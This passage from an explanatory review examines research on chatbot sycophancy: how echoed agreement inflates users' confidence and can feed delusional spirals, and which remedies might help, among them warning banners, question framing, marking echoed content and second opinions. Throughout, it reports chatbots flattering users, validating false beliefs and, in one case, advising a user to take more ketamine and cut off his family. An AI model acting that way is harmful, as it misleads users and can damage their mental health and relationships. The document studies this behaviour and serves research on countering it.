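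Users may persuade themselves by developing their ideas at length. One participant in the logs gave the chatbot a lot of text about AI consciousness, and writing or rereading it might strengthen a belief regardless of what the chatbot says. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with written scenarios largely avoids this problem because participants read a reply instead of holding a conversation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also found no evidence that extra time to think explained its results.

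Finally, some people may be vulnerable before they open a chatbot. In Moore and colleagues' logs, 15 of the 19 users had at least five messages in which Gemini detected a statement about having a mental disorder, including self-diagnoses, and 16 had at least five about feeling isolated. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* suggests that AI may set off a spiral without creating the underlying predisposition. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) notes that documented cases include people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant use or disrupted sleep, but also people with no psychiatric history.

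Experiments that assign people to groups at random can rule out prior vulnerability as the reason the groups differ. The table shows which of the other explanations each study addresses.

| Study | Explanations it excludes or weakens | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, chat logs | None | All |
| Cheng and colleagues, written scenarios | Prior vulnerability, long elaboration by the user | Flattery, familiarity |
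| Cheng and colleagues, recalled conflicts | Prior vulnerability, most fabricated facts | Flattery, familiarity, elaboration |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Prior vulnerability, extra thinking time, enjoyment as the cause of the shift in choices | Familiarity, useful new information |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Prior vulnerability | Flattery, familiarity, elaboration, new arguments |

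Random assignment rules out vulnerability as the cause of the average difference, but a chatbot might still affect vulnerable people much more than everyone else. It could have a small average effect on paid volunteers and still severely harm a few users.

### The amplification spiral

In *Characterising the spiral*, psychiatrists from King's College London and a German university propose an "amplification spiral" that combines several of these causes. According to Futurism, they identify three features of chatbots that may reinforce false beliefs when they occur together: chatbots mirror the way a user speaks, give highly personal replies, and avoid contradicting her.

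A reply in the user's own style is easy to read and may therefore feel true. A personal reply can connect a general idea to events in her life, which can look like new evidence for the idea. If the chatbot also avoids contradicting her, she loses a chance to discover her mistake. Double-counting may contribute to her overconfidence, but these features could produce it without double-counting.

The clinical account also explains how users acquire new false beliefs. Persuasion bias can't explain this, because repetition may make a person surer of a claim but doesn't supply new ones. In the logs, false beliefs often became more elaborate as well as stronger. Moore and colleagues describe a participant who started by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another was brainstorming inventions when the chatbot encouraged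 ideas such as hair that works as an antenna for consciousness. To explain these cases, we need to know how the user and the chatbot built the story as well as how often they repeated it.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also look for the risk in how people's biases interact with chatbots' habits. Their simulations show how the user's and the chatbot's beliefs could both intensify as each responds to the other. On this view, it may be a mistake to ask which of them is responsible, since neither would have reached the same belief alone.

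The account is still a hypothesis. Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create 'Amplification Spiral' that Could Trigger 'AI Psychosis'* reports that the psychiatrists say so themselves, and that they know of no case that establishes a causal link between using AI and developing delusions. The account is also hard to test as a whole, because almost any harmful conversation will contain some mirroring, personal detail and agreement. Researchers would have to remove one feature at a time. If the features depend on one another, removing any one should greatly reduce the effect.

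### An experiment that could isolate double-counting

To find out whether double-counting makes users overconfident, researchers could show people the same words and change only what they know about where the words came from. Participants would answer factual questions and state their confidence. The researchers would use questions on which a chatbot, asked separately, had given the same answer as the participant. They would then divide participants at random into four groups:

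- **Labelled restatement.** Participants see their answer in new words, with a note that the chatbot has only rephrased it and hasn't checked it.
- **Unlabelled restatement.** They see the same text without the note.
- **Independent agreement.** They see the same text, with a truthful note that the chatbot had reached this answer before seeing theirs.
- **No reply.** They spend the same amount of time reconsidering their answer.

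Everyone in the first three groups reads the same claim in the same tone, so familiarity and flattery should affect them about equally. The group that gets no reply shows how much confidence changes when people simply think again. No group receives invented evidence, and random assignment balances prior vulnerability across the groups.

| Cause of the rise in confidence | Labelled restatement | Unlabelled restatement | Independent agreement |
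|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaking a restatement for a second opinion | No rise | Rises almost as much as with independent agreement | Rises |
| Counting a restatement despite knowing its source | Rises | Rises | Rises by a similar amount |
| Familiarity or flattery alone | Rises | Rises by the same amount | Rises by the same amount |
| Thinking again | Same as with no reply | Same as with no reply | Same as with no reply |

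If confidence rose equally in all three groups, there would still be some doubt about the cause. Double-counting could explain the result, since readers in Yousif and colleagues' study gave weight to repeated reports even when they knew the reports shared a source. Familiarity could produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, researchers could compare the effect of repeating a participant's exact words with the effect of paraphrasing them. Her own words should feel more familiar, but she is less likely to mistake them for somebody else's opinion. If the paraphrase raises her confidence more, double-counting is the better explanation.

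The size of the rise in confidence after a restatement means little by itself, because people may not trust the chatbot much anyway. A better measure is the rise in log odds after an unlabelled restatement divided by the rise after independent agreement, with any change in the no-reply group first subtracted from each. Suppose participants start at 75% and a restatement takes them to 80%. If independent agreement takes them to 90%, they give the restatement about a quarter of the weight of a real second opinion. If independent agreement also takes them only to 80%, they give both the same weight, which means they aren't distinguishing an echo from new evidence.

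Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. Among the players who used the unmodified chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's puzzle, changes in confidence had a standard deviation of 22.7 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between groups. With 50 people in each group, the difference would have to be about 13 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

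The researchers could also ask participants a week later how confident they are. By then, some people might remember the claim but forget the note that the chatbot had only rephrased it. If confidence rose during that week in the group that saw labelled restatements, but not in the group that got no reply, the label would have only delayed the error.

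## Do warnings restore calibration in real users?

A warning restores calibration only if it makes people less sure of the claims a chatbot has echoed without changing their confidence in well-supported claims. In the largest experiment on sycophancy warnings, the warnings made people trust a sycophantic chatbot slightly less but had no clear effect on how right people thought they were. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the warnings restored calibration.

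### A banner above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners, which stayed above the chat for all eight turns. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

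The table shows the effect of each banner in standard deviations, compared with no label. An asterisk marks the statistically significant effects.

| Outcome | AI, not human | May agree when you are wrong | Same warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
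| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. However, the warnings may have had a small effect on both. The drop in people's belief that they were right (0.08 or 0.09) was nearly as large as the drop in the chatbot's perceived objectivity (0.11), although only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant.

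The researchers also decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals for the two sycophancy warnings include improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive by this standard. For willingness to repair the relationship, only the longer warning met the standard for ineffectiveness.

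Even an improvement of 0.20 would be modest. In the earlier live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to a critical one. That gap is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging by the published confidence interval. At best, the warnings would close about a third of it, and the observed effect would close about a seventh. But some of the gap came from the other chatbot's criticism, which a warning label can't replace. The banner experiment had no group without a chatbot, so we don't know how much influence there was to remove.

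The test favoured a general warning in one respect, because the chatbot took the user's side throughout and people would have been right to distrust all of its support. An ordinary chatbot sometimes has good reasons to agree, and the experiment can't show what harm a warning would do in those cases.

It also can't show whether anyone became better calibrated, because participants rated whether their own behaviour was right or wrong and the researchers had no independent verdict on the disputes. A lower rating would be an improvement for someone who had behaved badly and a mistake for someone who hadn't. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju (2026), with an outcome closer to calibration, in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused in political discussions.

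### Telling people that the adviser is a machine

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that attempts to counteract sycophancy "failed entirely" in the 2026 *Science* version of Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. This is roughly accurate about the two things the researchers varied, but neither was a warning about sycophancy.

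A neutral, machine-like reply influenced people's judgements as much as a warm, human-sounding one. An experiment with 801 people, which the 2025 version did not include, tested the effect of the reply's apparent source. Participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI-generated reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Sycophantic replies made people feel more in the right by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the two labels.

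People trusted the morals of a reply's source about 1.1 points less when they believed it was an AI rather than a human. This drop was larger than the one the banners produced, yet the sycophantic replies still swayed people just as much. The result is therefore better evidence than the banner experiment that lower trust need not mean less influence.

Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. A warning that made the adviser seem less objective might therefore help, though people may also have called a reply objective because it had already convinced them. Cheng and colleagues suggested that transparency cues or lessons about sycophancy could correct people's trust. The banner experiment, which four of them later worked on, gave that idea little support.

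### Teaching people to prompt differently

Training can teach people how to respond to sycophancy as well as warn them about it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested this kind of training with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in a survival scenario, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. They did this twice before training and twice after.

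All 60 participants watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general advice on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for agreement, leave their own assumptions out of their prompts, and ask for criticism and evidence. No group went without a warning, so the random comparison is between general and specific advice.

The specific advice did not improve people's final rankings or reduce the share of their wrong items that reappeared in the chatbot's recommendations. It did cut by about 74%, relative to the other group, the odds that the chatbot would put a wrong item in the same position the user had.

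Koyuturk and colleagues call these results preliminary. The specially trained group began with chatbot rankings that followed their own more closely, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. The study didn't measure confidence, so the users may have become more or less sure of their equally inaccurate answers.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, some participants named sycophancy or flattery as a notable drawback of AI tools. Talking to a chatbot affected their choices no differently from other participants' choices. This is only a rough check on whether knowing about sycophancy helps people resist it, because that knowledge wasn't randomly assigned, but it gives no sign that knowing protected them.

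### People who suspected flattery and carried on

Chandra and colleagues note from the chat transcripts that Eugene Torres, who believed he was living in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, kept spiralling even after they began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. Torres had started using his chatbot for office tasks in early 2025, and on its advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

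The two cases prove that suspicion isn't always enough, but they don't prove that it usually fails. Reporters wrote about these men because their spirals became serious, and would not have covered someone who grew suspicious on the second day and closed the app.

Their suspicion also came late, which may matter. In the simulations described earlier, a dozen agreeing replies in a row make a naive user almost certain of her opinion. If she then learns about sycophancy and discounts only the chatbot's later replies, she stays almost certain. To correct her confidence, she must also discount the replies she has already accepted. People who have built plans and relationships around a belief may find this much harder than discounting new replies.

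User studies suggest that people who notice sycophancy react in different ways. Chandra and colleagues quote one participant who compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. Another felt it was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way." In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), an early experiment with 100 people, participants trusted a deliberately sycophantic chatbot less than the standard ChatGPT and were less willing to keep using it.

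*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar split in online discussions of ChatGPT. About 9% of the discussions contained serious concerns about sycophancy, such as its potential to validate harmful thoughts, and about 1% described a loss of trust. Other users welcomed the behaviour, and some compared it to an accepted technique in psychotherapy. These percentages come from discussions among people who chose to post about the subject, so they don't measure how common each reaction is among users in general.

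Some of the people who realized that flattery had inflated their confidence lost motivation and began to doubt the quality of their work. This may be an overcorrection. Learning that a chatbot would have praised anything discredits the praise, but it doesn't show that the work is bad. A person who abandons a sound idea in response has become underconfident.

### Warnings about familiar claims

A warning might also have to counter the illusory truth effect, in which a claim feels truer because a person has encountered it before. Psychologists have tested warnings against this effect, though not with chatbots.

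Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), in *Unveiling the truth*, told participants that repetition makes claims seem truer and asked them to prevent this effect. In their first experiment, the warning did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, which added reminders and questions to check that people understood the instruction, the warning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Before people first saw a set of claims, Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020), in *Only half of what I'll tell you is true*, warned them that half would be false. This also reduced the effect.

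These results are somewhat more encouraging than those for sycophancy labels, and the difference between Nadarevic and Aßfalg's experiments suggests one reason. People may need to understand a warning well enough to apply it to each claim as they judge it. A banner that stays in the same place for a whole conversation doesn't prompt them to do this.

The driver would also have a harder task than the participants, who could ask themselves whether a statement had already appeared in the experiment. She would have to remember, perhaps several days later, that the paragraph about wheel bearings repeated her own message, possibly in different words.

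### Why a general warning can miss

A general warning can lower a person's trust in everything a chatbot writes without helping her identify which replies just repeat her own claims. The following worked example is not an experimental result.

Suppose the driver's evidence that her bearing is worn has a likelihood ratio of 3, so she should be 75% confident. She treats the chatbot's opinion as equally strong evidence, but after reading a warning she gives it half the weight, which means taking the square root of its likelihood ratio. If the chatbot agrees with her, her odds become 3 × √3, or about 5.2 to 1, and her confidence is 84%.

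| Chatbot's reply | Right confidence | With full weight | With half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo of her view | 75% | 90% | 84% |
| Independent agreement | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| Independent disagreement | 50% | 50% | 63% |

The warning reduces her overconfidence after an echo but makes her underconfident after independent agreement. No single weight is right for both, because she should give an echo no weight and an independent opinion full weight.

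The last row shows that a warning meant to curb overconfidence can also increase it. If the chatbot has looked at separate evidence and disagrees, her confidence should drop to 50%, but the warning keeps it at 63%.

A general discount can still give good calibration on average. If half of the agreement she receives is echo and half is independent, her claims will be true 82.5% of the time, close to the 84% she assigns them. But she can't tell the echoed claims, which are true 75% of the time, from the independently supported ones, which are true 90% of the time. If she would pay for a new bearing only when at least 85% sure, she would never pay, even when an independent check justified it.

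Her average confidence also matches her accuracy only if her discount fits how often the chatbot echoes her. If nine in ten agreements are echoes, her claims are true 76.5% of the time, but she is still 84% confident. She can't work out how large the discount should be from a banner that says "may".

Many users also trust AI too little to begin with. The crowd workers and radiologists discussed earlier gave an AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight. Lowering their trust further would make them ignore more good advice, and they could still double-count the advice they accepted. The ordinary chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it, yet people who talked to it became more accurate, so they would have been worse off ignoring it.

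People might do better if they could spot sycophantic replies, but they seem to look for the wrong signs. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment by Rathje and colleagues that separated the effects of validation and a one-sided selection of facts. The selection of facts was the main reason people became more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A user who has learned to distrust compliments may therefore still accept one-sided facts.

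Similarly, in a study by Sun and Wang, a chatbot that agreed with people without flattering them gained their trust. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* reports the researchers' concern that this effect could be used to make people trust chatbots more than the technology deserves.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other reasons why labels may fail. Sycophancy may work by making users feel understood, which the banners didn't change. Users may also accept that flattery sways other people but doubt that it sways them. A label might even increase reliance if it makes users think they understand how the chatbot works. Selective facts could be a fourth explanation, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

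### Asking before telling

Users can prevent some echoes by leaving their opinions out of their questions. The driver could ask why a car's hum changes in turns, without mentioning that she suspects a bearing. The chatbot then couldn't adapt its answer to her suspicion.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested this idea on chatbots in *Ask don't tell*. They found the models were more sycophantic towards statements than questions, and more so when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person. *It agrees because you pushed back*, a guide for users, summarizes the result as near-zero sycophancy for questions. Dubois and colleagues also had models turn a user's statement into a question before answering, which reduced sycophancy more than an instruction not to be sycophantic.

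These experiments measured what chatbots wrote rather than what people came to believe. The closest test on users is the training by Koyuturk and colleagues, which advised people to remove personal assumptions from their prompts. It did not make them more accurate. Participants may not have followed the advice consistently, and it is hard to discuss a ranking with a chatbot without revealing it.

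A related remedy is to get the chatbot's answer before stating a view, so that its agreement can't be a response to the user's opinion. But the agreement can still rest on the user's evidence. If the driver reports that the hum changes in turns and the chatbot suggests a worn bearing, it may have drawn this conclusion from her observation alone, which she has already counted. The radiologists likewise double-counted the X-ray they shared with the AI, even though it never saw their opinions.

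She can avoid this by holding back her observation as well. She might first ask how often bearings cause a hum in her model of car. If the chatbot answers from reliable repair records, she can combine its odds with her own evidence without counting anything twice. But the chatbot can't help her interpret the hum until she describes it, and if it then says the hum points to a bearing, she should not count the hum again. Nobody appears to have tested whether ordinary users can follow this procedure, or whether it improves their calibration.

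### Marking what came from the user

A chatbot could instead show which parts of its reply came from the user, so that the user knows what to count as new evidence. In the driver's case, it might say that she supplied the observation about the hum, that it found the figure on worn bearings in repair records, and that it did not check her diagnosis.

Marking echoed claims has not been tested with chatbot users, and the evidence on repeated information is mixed. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, a hint to think about where reports came from removed most of the double-counting. But in the news-article experiments by Yousif and colleagues, repetition still swayed readers who correctly identified a shared source. Marks may work better when they call for a simple response, such as ignoring the marked passage when weighing the evidence.

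Marks would also expose some echoes better than others. It is easy to mark a restatement, but harder to mark a fact that the chatbot selected because it suits the user, since that fact does come from somewhere else. A link to a mechanic's forum would make the fact look independent, even if the chatbot would have found an equally good link for a driver who suspected her tyres instead. For this kind of echo, it would be more useful to report how many relevant sources the chatbot had found on each side.

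*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) calls for ways to identify harmful sycophancy as it happens, partly because users are unlikely to notice it. A reliable detector could attach warnings to particular replies instead of the whole conversation. In the worked example, the driver could then ignore an echo and still give everything else full weight. Detector errors could reduce the benefit, because users might assume that a reply without a warning meant the chatbot had checked their claim.

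### Searching more broadly

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined a similar problem in 21 studies of search engines and chatbots. People tend to choose search terms that reflect what they already believe. For example, someone who thinks caffeine is harmful may search for its risks. The results are relevant to the search but one-sided, so people's beliefs change little.

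Prompting users to correct for their narrow searches had limited success. Changing the search engine or chatbot to return broader results worked better, leading people to revise their beliefs more without having to notice any bias in their own questions. Similarly, players in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle found the rule far more often when their sequences no longer depended on their guesses.

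Both remedies change the information people receive. The puzzle provides stronger evidence about accuracy because it had a right answer. Leung and Urminsky mainly measured how far people's beliefs moved, and a larger shift improves calibration only if the broader results justify it. For example, a chatbot that always presented two sides could make a well-established claim look doubtful.

### Going to a separate source

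The driver could also ask a mechanic, who can inspect the bearing. If he reaches the same conclusion without knowing her theory, his agreement is evidence for it, and the more reliable he is, the stronger that evidence is.

A second chatbot is cheaper than a second mechanic but less independent. It probably learned from much of the same text as the first chatbot, so it may share the same mistakes. If she tells it what the first one concluded, it may just repeat that conclusion. She should start a new conversation, leave out her opinion and the first chatbot's, and still give the answer less weight than a second mechanic's.

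However, a second chatbot may have helped Brooks. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in *The New York Times* in 2025 that his belief broke down after he described his theory to Google's Gemini, which judged it very unlikely to be true. Gemini had not spent weeks developing the theory with him. This is one case, and a different chatbot might have encouraged him, but it suggests that an outside opinion can correct a false belief when a person's own suspicions have not.

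### Changing what the chatbot contributes

Kong and colleagues propose training an AI to supply information the user doesn't already have. They argue that this could make people more accurate even if the AI became no more accurate. It should also improve calibration. In the earlier example, as the evidence overlapped more, the driver's actual error rose but the error she expected stayed the same. Reducing the overlap brings her accuracy closer to her confidence, even if she doesn't know the overlap exists.

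The proposal has not been tried on users. A chatbot would need a good idea of what each user already knows, some of which her messages would reveal. A long answer that left out everything she had mentioned could be hard to follow. The chatbot would also have to choose new facts impartially, because a reply made up entirely of new facts that support her view could still mislead her.

The most direct remedy is to make chatbots less sycophantic, but users may not trust the result. When a chatbot was instructed to be objective, people in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* trusted it about half a point less, on a five-point scale, than the ordinary version, and they were less satisfied with it. According to PsyPost, participants in research by Rathje and colleagues tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If people discount a chatbot because it disagrees,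 they give least weight to the replies that could correct them.

Users don't necessarily want as much agreement as possible. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* were slightly less willing to use the more sycophantic version of the chatbot again than the ordinary one. The researchers also compared their ordinary chatbot with 54 other models and found that its sycophancy was typical, with no clear upward trend over time. Developers therefore seem to have little to gain from making chatbots more sycophantic, but the low ratings for the objective chatbot suggest that they might lose users by making them less so.
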